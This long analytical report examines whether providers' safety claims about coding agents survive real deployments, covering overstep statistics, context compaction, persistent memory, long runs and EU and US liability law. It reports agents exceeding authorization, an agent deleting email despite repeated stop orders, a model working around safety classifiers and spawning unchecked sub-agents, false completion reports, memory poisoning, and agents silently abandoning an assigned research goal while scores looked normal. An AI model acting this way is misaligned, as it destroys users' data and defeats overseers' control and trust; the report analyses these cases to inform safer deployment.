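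Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorized in one of them. This is too strong, because they built the tasks from known failures and added pressure to each. They also switched off any access controls that would have blocked the unauthorized actions, to see what the models would do. But they may have missed some kinds of overstep, because they counted only those listed in each contract and designed every run to last no more than five minutes.

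They ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. If every run had an independent 19.2 per cent chance of overstepping, an agent would overstep at least once in about 47 per cent of these sets of three. The actual figure was 24.3 per cent, which suggests that an agent tends to overstep on the same tasks each time and to handle the others reliably. This helps providers, because they can look for the problem tasks and describe them to integrators, who can then judge whether their own work is similar. But an integrator whose daily work resembles one of the problem tasks should expect a rate far above the average.

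### Complaints and incident counts

Users' reports show how agents overstep outside tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They found 4,367 posts describing a failure in how an agent carried out delegated work, with 6,623 separate failures in total. Of these failures, 7.5 per cent were unrequested extra work, 4.2 per cent were consequential actions taken without asking, and only 1.2 per cent were needless requests for permission. The most common failure, at 15.4 per cent, was agents continuing to run without making progress.

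It would be a mistake to read these figures as saying that agents exceed their task 7.5 per cent of the time. They are shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many runs went well. If a failure of type *k* occurs in a fraction *f* of runs, and people notice and report a fraction *v* of those, its share of all complaints is:

*f*ₖ*v*ₖ / Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Suppose that, in 10,000 runs, agents exceed their task 200 times and get stuck in a loop 100 times. Users report one in 100 of the first kind, which they rarely notice, and one in ten of the second. That produces two complaints about exceeding the task and ten about loops. Exceeding the task is twice as common but accounts for only a sixth of the complaints. If the provider then fixed every loop, its share would rise to 100 per cent without any change in how often it happened. (All these numbers are invented.)

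A survey by Mittal and colleagues confirms that complaints are an incomplete record of failures. The researchers described kinds of failure to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced them. The ranking by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure on their own. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so complaints may be least complete for the failures that matter most to a safety claim.

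The same caution applies to incident databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* finds a "boundary violation", in which an agent went further than the user had asked, in 261 of 695 incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. But the category is broad and includes cases unrelated to permissions, such as an image editor that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photo. According to the paper, its counts describe what people reported, not how often failures happen.

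Anthropic reports in its September system card that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run.

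| Source | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.2% | Test runs with built-in pressure to overstep |
| Mittal and colleagues | 7.5% | Failures described in Reddit posts |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 37.6% | Publicly documented incidents |
| Anthropic | Under 0.01% | Monitored responses from one model in use at Anthropic |

The first and last figures look contradictory but needn't be. Suppose one ordinary run in 100 contains the kind of pressure that Zhang and colleagues built into every task, and that the agent oversteps in 19.2 per cent of those. It then oversteps in about 0.19 per cent of all runs. If each run has 200 responses and each overstep takes up one of them, that is about 0.001 per cent of responses, well within Anthropic's figure. (The frequency of pressure and the length of the run are invented.)

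A rate per response can also lead an integrator to underestimate a risk. If each response had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of containing a workaround, about 2 per cent of 200-response runs would contain at least one. The true figure may be much lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit and the incidents may cluster in a few runs. It may also be higher, because the monitoring may miss some incidents and working around a control is only one way to overstep. For such a figure to be useful to the shop, a provider would have to give it per run, list the behaviours counted and estimate how many its monitor catches.

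### What each kind of limit can support

The shop's conditions look alike on a list, but they rest on three different things:

| What the limit rests on | Examples from the shop | Evidence the shop can collect | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical barrier | No logins to the production database, a closed firewall, a two-hour timer | A forbidden attempt that fails | The agent can't cause harm by this route while the barrier is in place |
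| A person's attention | Approval of deletions, review of deployment scripts | The share of planted requests that the reviewer refuses | A catch rate for these reviewers with this workload |
| The model's restraint | Fixing only the bug in question, asking before a risky step | The rate of overstepping in tests with the same model, harness and prompt | A rate for tasks like the tested ones |

An approval step is partly a barrier, because the harness holds a deletion until a person approves it. The shop can therefore say with confidence that no deletion happens without a person's agreement, but it can be much less confident that the person will refuse a harmful deletion. A classifier is similar, because the harness enforces its decisions but some of them will be wrong. Both controls can support a claim about how often harmful actions are blocked, but not a guarantee that they always are.

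Barriers support the strongest safety claims, but only if the people using the agent can't remove them. A permission check that a developer can bypass at the start of a session works only if the developer is willing to put up with it, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Administrators can set one permission mode for a whole organisation and disable auto mode. Anyone making a safety claim that relies on a barrier should therefore say who can switch it off.

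After something goes wrong, people may change their instructions rather than add barriers. When Mittal and colleagues asked users who had experienced a failure what they would change in the longer term, 36 per cent said the instructions they give the agent, the most common answer. Better instructions may well help, but the limit still depends on the model following them.

Neither attention nor restraint, at the rates measured so far, comes close to supporting a ceiling of one harmful run in 10,000 by itself. They can still reduce a risk that barriers have already made small. If the agent can reach live data in only one run in 1,000, because a password occasionally slips past the scan, and it would do damage in 2 per cent of those runs, the risk is one in 50,000 before anyone reviews anything. (These numbers are invented too.)

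The shop can also depend less on its approvers' attention by adding a barrier, such as a daily copy of its customer data that neither the agent nor the release system can reach. If an approver accepts a bad deletion, the shop loses at most a day of records. The copy doesn't prevent leaks, so for that part of the claim the shop still has to rely on its firewall and on keeping real customer data away from the agent.

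## Persistent memory and runs that last for days

The online shop's agent starts every session from a clean workspace and stops within two hours, as did the agents in the provider's 30,000 test runs. An agent that keeps working from one day to the next can fall outside the claim even if it has the same model, tools and credentials, because it acts on text that no test run contained, such as summaries of its earlier work, its notes from last week or a message from another agent.

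A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness sends it the instructions, the conversation so far and the latest tool results. This must all fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. When a run outgrows the window, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarizes the older text and the harness drops the original. With persistent memory, the agent saves notes to a file and reads them in later sessions.

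### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent delete her email after she had told it to wait for her permission. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and messaging apps. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had first tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it did as she asked.

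Yue then gave the agent her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction got lost in the process. Her screenshots show the agent searching 20 messages at a time, then switching to a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

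At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

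Yue gave this explanation herself, and compaction may not have been the only cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and later wondered whether she had missed one.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had tested for weeks on a separate inbox, which is more than many integrators do. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even another year of testing on it wouldn't have shown what happens after compaction. A two-hour limit wouldn't have saved her email either, because the deletions took minutes. The real inbox differed in the amount of text, which a provider would miss if it limited run length only in hours. A provider should also state how many compactions its test runs went through.

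Compaction can happen many times in a long run. Suppose each one preserves a given instruction 99 times out of 100, and a run that lasts several days goes through 60 of them. The instruction then survives to the end in only about 55 per cent of runs. (The numbers are invented.)

An instruction is safer in a file that the harness sends to the model at every step, and OpenClaw has such files. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, but this relies on the model to identify what is important. A mailbox login that could read but not delete email would have been safer still, because it would have blocked deletions regardless of what was in the model's context. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved a rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without explicit approval. But an OpenClaw agent can edit its own memory, so it could later change or delete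 that rule.

Losing an instruction can also cause a monitor to miss a violation. Anthropic's description of its monitoring, as quoted by thezvi, includes one automated monitor that reads only what the model writes and another that also reads a sample of the prompts. If a prompt contains a summary that omits the user's prohibition on deletion, a monitor reading it may not flag a deletion. The harness should therefore give the monitor the original instruction from a separate record.

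### What an agent writes down and reads again

*Agents of Chaos*, which placed its agents at L2 on one autonomy scale, tested six OpenClaw agents with persistent memory for 14 days. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, chat access, an unrestricted command line and its own virtual machine, which stayed on around the clock. Each agent kept a file of long-term memories and a daily log, and could edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then talked to the agents, some making ordinary requests and some trying to break them.

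The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Uchibeke (2026) notes in *Before the Tool Call* that the agents gave out US social security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request. One agent was trying to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting the message, so it disabled its email program and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

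In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. In a short test, the run ends with that false report, but an agent with persistent memory may base later work on it. For example, if the shop's agent wrongly notes on Monday that it has removed a production password from a settings file, it has no obvious reason to check the file on Tuesday.

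An attacker can use the same route by planting text in a web page or a customer's complaint. In this attack, called memory poisoning, the text gets into the agent's notes and later sessions read it as the agent's own. Memory makes each successful attack last much longer, even if the model is no easier to fool. Suppose, with numbers that are also invented, that an attack gets into the notes in one session out of 10,000 and the shop runs 20 sessions a day. Without memory, the attack affects 0.01 per cent of sessions. If the notes are permanent and nobody finds the planted line, the chance that they contain one after a year is about 52 per cent, and on average about 29 per cent of that year's sessions will have run with it.

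Agents with memory also soon differ from the version that was tested. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits that three of the agents made to text files in 335 sessions over 22 days, or about two per session. Of these edits, 71 were to the long-term memory files. Many of the edits were harmless essays and logs, but a provider that tested these agents on the first day would have known little about the files they were reading by the third week.

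*Agents of Chaos* is better evidence about memory than about long unsupervised runs, because people started most of the agents' actions and the scheduled tasks meant to let the agents work alone often failed to run. The study also had no comparison group of agents without memory, so it doesn't show how many of the failures memory caused. Red-teaming of this kind, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can prove that a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. The study's website lists six safety behaviours alongside ten vulnerabilities.

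Switching off the memory feature may not stop information from carrying over between sessions. The shop erases its agent's workspace after each session, but the agent's code changes and comments remain in the repository. If an attacker gets the agent to write a misleading comment on Monday, the agent can still read it on Tuesday. A condition that "nothing carries over" should therefore cover every place where the agent can both write and later read, including tickets, shared documents and its own sent email.

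### A shared notebook

Sometimes the text that changes an agent's behaviour comes from another agent, with no attacker involved. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, details an episode from Anthropic's own alignment research that the company included in its August 2026 Risk Report. Researchers had asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scorer, while the researchers mostly followed the scores and summaries.

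In its reasoning, one agent raised the concern that it was helping to get around safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had abandoned the original aim.

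This is a form of goal drift, in which an agent gradually comes to work towards something other than what it was asked to do. thezvi has some sympathy for the agents, because techniques for making models misaligned are dangerous in the wrong hands, and suspects the process was at fault more than the model. thezvi also thinks the agents should have refused openly. For a safety claim, the motive matters less than the way the change spread. The same habit of following a colleague's note could spread a bad shortcut, such as skipping a slow test, through the shop's agents.

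Testing agents one at a time would underestimate this. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 1 per cent chance of writing a note that changes the assignment. If they work separately, about 1 per cent of the work departs from the original assignment on average. If they share a notebook and all follow any such note, the entire group has an 18 per cent chance of departing from it. The average loss depends on how early the note appears, but the agents now fail together and can no longer catch each other's errors.

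Shared text can also spread caution. In one failed attack in *Agents of Chaos*, the agents coordinated about a suspicious request to look through their configuration files. The notebook also helped the researchers because it contained the reason for the change in plain words. According to the blog post, such problems will be much harder to trace if agents stop writing their reasons in shared text.

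### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Old instructions can also affect what agents are permitted to do in a new task. thezvi describes another incident from Anthropic's August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended assignment that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't monitoring this employee's AI use. Because of instructions left over from earlier, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. One agent then deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by accident, and staff found it and shut it down only because of those deletions. Without logs, Anthropic couldn't establish exactly what the agent had been trying to do.

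Memory can turn a single approval into something like a permanent one. Suppose a developer at the shop lets the agent delete an old test table on Monday, and the agent notes that the developer is happy for it to delete old tables. On Thursday it finds another old table, which the accounts department still uses. The developer never authorized that deletion, but a model reading the note could easily conclude that they had. The harness should record what a person approved, for which object and until when, rather than rely on the agent's description.

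### The arithmetic of long runs

Even if nothing about the agent changes, a longer run gives it more chances to fail. If the chance of a breach is *h* at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With *h* at 0.01 per cent, this is about 1 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 10,000.

The same problem affects test results. If a provider runs 300 tests without a failure, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent per run, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce 300 clean runs only about one time in 20. For runs *k* times as long, at a constant hazard (the chance of failure per unit of time), *n* clean tests give an upper limit of:

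1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*)

With 300 tests and runs 50 times as long, the upper limit on the true rate is about 39 per cent, though the rate may be zero.

If the shop wants its agent to work for a whole week, 84 times the two-hour limit, then at a constant hazard the ceiling rises from one in 10,000 per run to about one in 120. To restore the original ceiling for week-long runs, the provider would need about five million hours of failure-free testing, or 575 years of agent time. Running 1,000 agents at once would shorten the test to about 30 weeks, but the provider might well have replaced the model by then.

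In practice, the risk of a breach at each step is rarely constant. It can fall if the riskiest steps, such as setting up access to a new system, come first, or if the agent finds and repairs its early mistakes. Risk may also be concentrated in certain assignments. In an extreme case, one assignment in 100 always leads to a breach within 100 steps and the other 99 never do, so the risk is 1 per cent after 100 steps and still 1 per cent after 10,000. Agents in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* tended to overstep on the same tasks each time, which is some evidence of such clustering.

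Hazards can also increase as an agent accumulates notes and permissions and people stop monitoring it. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of persistent agents, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that errors accumulate across a chain of tools, and that one uncorrected mistake can derail every later step.

The formula for longer runs doesn't apply if the hazard depends on an event that never occurs in testing. For example, Yue's clean runs on her test inbox before the first compaction put no upper bound on the risk after it, however many she collected.

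### How long agents and tests run

A few examples give an idea of the gap, though they are not enough to establish a typical run:

| | Length | Compared with a five-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in *Act on Your Behalf* | At most 5 minutes | 1 |
| The shop's limit (invented) | 2 hours | 24 |
| Anthropic's experiments with agent swarms | 12 hours | 144 |
| The notebook episode before anyone noticed | 3 days | 864 |
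| *Agents of Chaos* | 14 days | 4,032 |

In Anthropic's swarm experiments, each agent had its own virtual machine and shared a forum and a code repository with the others. Anthropic varied the number of agents, the model and the instructions, but ran every swarm for 12 hours. That is long compared with most of the experiments described so far, but only a sixth of the time that the notebook problem went unnoticed.

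Clock time is also an imperfect measure of how much work an agent does. An agent that stays on for 14 days may spend most of them waiting for a message, while another may take thousands of steps in an afternoon. The figure for *Agents of Chaos* therefore exaggerates how much continuous work its agents did. A provider should report the number of steps and compactions in its tests as well as their length, and say whether the agents began with empty memories.

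### Expiry dates, resets and tests with a history

An expiry date deals most directly with permissions that accumulate. Uchibeke proposes a signed "passport" that lists what an agent may do and up to what limits. A program checks the passport before every tool call and refuses the call if the passport has expired or the authorization service is unavailable. The published algorithm checks only whether the passport's status is active and never reads a clock, so another part of the system has to mark the passport as expired on time.

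In Uchibeke's tests, attackers who tried to talk a model into forbidden actions succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. By the same arithmetic as before, zero in 879 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.34 per cent. Uchibeke's company develops the system. The result concerns strict limits in general, not expiry dates in particular, and the system doesn't catch permitted actions that have unintended effects. An expiry date would have disabled a forgotten production password at the shop, but it wouldn't remove a planted note or restore a lost instruction. An expiry date that takes effect in the middle of a database repair can also cause damage.

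Memory resets work better against planted text and stored errors. In the earlier example, erasing the notes every week would reduce the share of affected sessions from 29 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Erasing them after every session would reduce it to 0.01 per cent, but the agent would have to relearn the shop's code each time. A full reset would also delete useful rules, including the one Yue's agent wrote after its mistake. The shop could avoid this by keeping its rules in a file the agent can't edit and restoring that file after each reset.

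Periodic re-approval, in which a person confirms the assignment and the permissions at set intervals, is the main defence against drift. These requests can cause approval fatigue like any others, so they should be rare and contain information worth reading. A progress score wouldn't have helped in the notebook episode. The blog post recommends that people read random samples of raw logs and output instead of the model's own summaries. At the shop, a developer could compare the original assignment with the agent's current notes every morning. Drift could still go unnoticed for a day, but probably not for three. A daily check is too slow for dangerous actions. NVIDIA's security guidance, which Uchibeke cites, recommends fresh confirmation for each one, even if a person has approved the same action before.

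A provider can't learn from these measures how an agent with three weeks of notes will behave, so it has to test one. It could copy a workspace that has been in use for weeks, remove the private data and start its tests from there, which is much faster than running every test for three weeks. It could force several compactions and check whether the agent still waits for permission. Yue could have found her problem in an afternoon by testing on a copy of her full inbox. The provider could also plant a false note and see whether later sessions act on it.

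Such tests need many different histories, because a thousand runs from one saved workspace give little evidence about how the agent would behave in another. The provider can create artificial histories, but the real ones belong to its customers, who may not want to share them. An integrator that wants to use memory may therefore have to run these tests itself, on its own agent, and repeat them as the notes grow.

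## Whether a stated limit shifts legal responsibility

Suppose the manual for the online shop's coding agent requires a person to approve every deletion. The shop finds this slow and switches the step off, and the agent later deletes a live customer table. The provider's safety claim doesn't cover that run, but the provider may still be legally responsible, depending on who is complaining, what they lost and whether the provider could reasonably have built the limit into the product.

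Regulation, mainly the EU's AI Act, creates duties that public authorities enforce. Product liability law decides when an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer, and contracts divide losses between companies. A written limit has the most effect in a contract and the least against an injured person who never agreed to it.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the AI Act, a company can be the "provider" of a model or of a system. A company that trains a model such as Claude or GPT is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds an AI system and sells it, or uses it under its own name, is the provider of that system. A shop that builds its own agent on someone else's model is therefore a system provider, and also a "deployer" because it uses the system in its work.

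The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the sources for identifying that purpose are instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A requirement that a person approve deletions can therefore be part of the intended purpose.

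Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. When a system provider states a limit, use beyond the limit becomes misuse. If the misuse is foreseeable, a provider of a high-risk system still has to deal with it:

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
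|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider of a high-risk system | Risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Foreseeable circumstances, in either kind of use, that may lead to harm |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system | A design that lets people prevent or reduce risks in either kind of use |
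| Use (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system |
| Documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The model's capabilities, limitations, intended tasks and acceptable use policy |

Article 9 also sets an order of priority. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if a harness could hold every deletion for approval, a sentence in the manual is not an adequate substitute.

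The duties in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products, and they are not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but not its high-risk duties.

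### How an integrator becomes the provider

Article 25 can move the system provider's duties to another company. According to the current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if a company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

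The company then has all the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. This happens whether or not the first provider prohibited the change. For rebranding, the companies can allocate the duties differently by contract, but Article 25 contains no such exception for the other two cases.

A stated limit does affect what the first provider owes its successor. The first provider normally has to cooperate closely with the new one, and the omnibus specified that this includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. None of these duties apply if the first provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

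That exception could make some deployments less safe, because an integrator that ignores the exclusion takes on all the duties but loses its right to the information it needs to meet them. Integrators would then get the least help with the deployments that differ most from what the provider tested.

The exception also covers only a ban on changing a system into a high-risk one, so a ban on unapproved deletions would not by itself trigger it. It cancels only the duties in its own paragraph of Article 25. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. That paragraph has no exception for a supplier that prohibited high-risk use.

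The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source components from its requirement for written agreements between suppliers and integrators, but it doesn't exempt general-purpose models. A company that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download may therefore need agreements with integrators it doesn't know. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to draft voluntary template terms, which could help, but only once a supplier knows who its customers are.

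Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an exclusion also fails if the provider's marketing contradicts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public bodies.

Integrators can take on these duties by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's usage policy forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but a company's employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might then be the provider of a high-risk system. A lawyer at the firm William Fry calls these rules a potential "massive time bomb" because companies may become providers without realising it.

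The details remain unsettled. The Commission's consultation on its draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification. None of these guidelines will bind the courts.

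### The missing approval step under the AI Act

The shop's bug-fixing agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because repairing a shop's software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Switching off the approval step doesn't change that. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change what a system is for. Giving the agent a production password wouldn't change its purpose either.

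The classification therefore takes little account of the things that most affect an agent's risk. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) makes the related criticism that agents don't fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the general-purpose model category, and that much of their risk depends on how they are deployed.

Suppose the shop buys a recruitment agent whose instructions require a person to review every rejection. The agent is high-risk from the start, and splitting its work among several agents probably wouldn't change that. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

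If the shop removes the review, it breaks its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions. It may also have made a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so removing the review could make the shop the agent's provider. The vendor's position is weaker if it supplied a switch for turning the review off, because the shop could then argue that the vendor had foreseen the change and should have assessed it.

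### What model providers must disclose

Model providers have had duties towards integrators since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that want to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include:

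- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- how the model can interact with outside hardware and software
- the technical means, such as tools and instructions for use, that integration requires
- the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the length of the context window

The list doesn't explicitly include the permissions, approval steps or run lengths that the provider tested. An integrator could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing these conditions, especially if the provider's safety claim depends on them. But a provider could cover much of the list with a usage policy and a general description, without stating any deployment conditions.

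CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the Act's defined roles. The shop may buy its agent from a software vendor that accesses the model through a cloud platform, and documentation the vendor receives may never reach the shop.

Adding tools to a model doesn't make the integrator the model's provider. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission suggested that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few integrators come near that threshold, and giving an agent more access, even all of the integrator's passwords, uses no training compute.

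The most capable models carry extra duties because they pose systemic risks such as major cyberattacks. The AI Act's criteria for identifying such models include their autonomy and the tools they can use. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice asks providers to consider, as sources of systemic risk:

- **Tools:** access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure
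- **Autonomy:** the ability to operate autonomously and to plan over long periods
- **Oversight:** how closely people supervise the model

Signatories also agree to update their risk assessment if they have reason to think it no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained tools or integrators use it in materially different ways. A single company switching off one approval step wouldn't require an update, but a widespread practice of doing so might if it made large-scale harm more likely. Claude Code users already commonly bypass permission checks.

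The Code also covers who inside the provider has to act on such information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These roles are internal to the provider, so they don't determine what the integrator must do.

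*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Even a strong response from the Commission wouldn't compensate the shop, because the companies owe these duties mainly to the regulator.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

A stated limit carries very little weight under another rule the omnibus created. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

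The European Union's explanation of the ban lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Together, the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also take into account that people may foreseeably get around them without significant technical changes. If that happens, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. A provider that only forbade such images in its terms would almost certainly fail this test.

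A company that uses one of these systems for lawful purposes doesn't break the ban, even if the provider's safeguards are inadequate. The ban therefore makes the provider responsible for preventing foreseeable misuse and punishes the user only for deliberate misuse.

This gives legal form to the view that providers should cover foreseeable deployments. It doesn't apply to agents that delete databases, but it shows that European lawmakers won't treat a usage policy as sufficient when they consider a harm serious enough and can describe it precisely. "Sexual images of a real person without consent" is much easier to define than "too much authority".

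### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

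The directive would probably help nobody in the case of the shop's deleted table. Only natural persons can claim, so the shop can't. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, such as the shop's table. If the agent had leaked the customers' addresses, they would have to claim under data protection law, mainly against the shop, because under the directive's recitals an invasion of privacy isn't enough for a claim by itself.

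Suppose instead that the shop sells a photo app with an agent that tidies customers' albums. The provider's manual requires the customer to approve every deletion, but the shop removes that step because people complain about it. The agent then deletes a customer's family photos. Because the photos are private data, the customer can claim for their loss unless a backup can restore them for free.

As the app's manufacturer, the shop will probably have to pay. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and few customers would expect an album organiser to erase their photos without asking. Courts consider a product's instructions, but also its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it.

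The model provider is in the position of a component manufacturer. It is liable if its component was defective and made the app defective, but it has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The stated limit helps the provider show that the model was safe enough with an approval step and that the shop's design, which lacked one, caused the loss.

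The defence is weaker if the model did something no reasonable integrator would have expected. If the customer asked the agent to remove blurry pictures and it deleted every album, the customer could argue that the model itself was defective. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could therefore find that the provider should have expected some apps to lack an approval step.

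If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. The provider may have to pay all of it first, even if it proves that the shop was also at fault, and then try to recover the money from the shop.

The directive also makes it easier to find out what the provider knew. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. In the photo case, that evidence might include tests of the model without an approval step. The provider is responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. If an update makes the model more likely to delete things, the provider can't defend itself by pointing to how well the original version behaved.

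### Warnings and removed guards in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

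If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, the Restatement requires it to do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The Supreme Court of Texas followed this approach in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez (1998). A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim despite a prominent label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available.

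A plaintiff suing over a coding agent could propose a harness that always waits for approval before deleting anything. The provider could reply that many customers need agents to work overnight, when nobody is available to approve. A recycle bin that keeps deleted tables for a week would be harder to argue against, because it reduces the damage without slowing the agent. A provider that had considered this option but chose to put a warning in the manual instead would find it harder to defend itself under the Texas approach.

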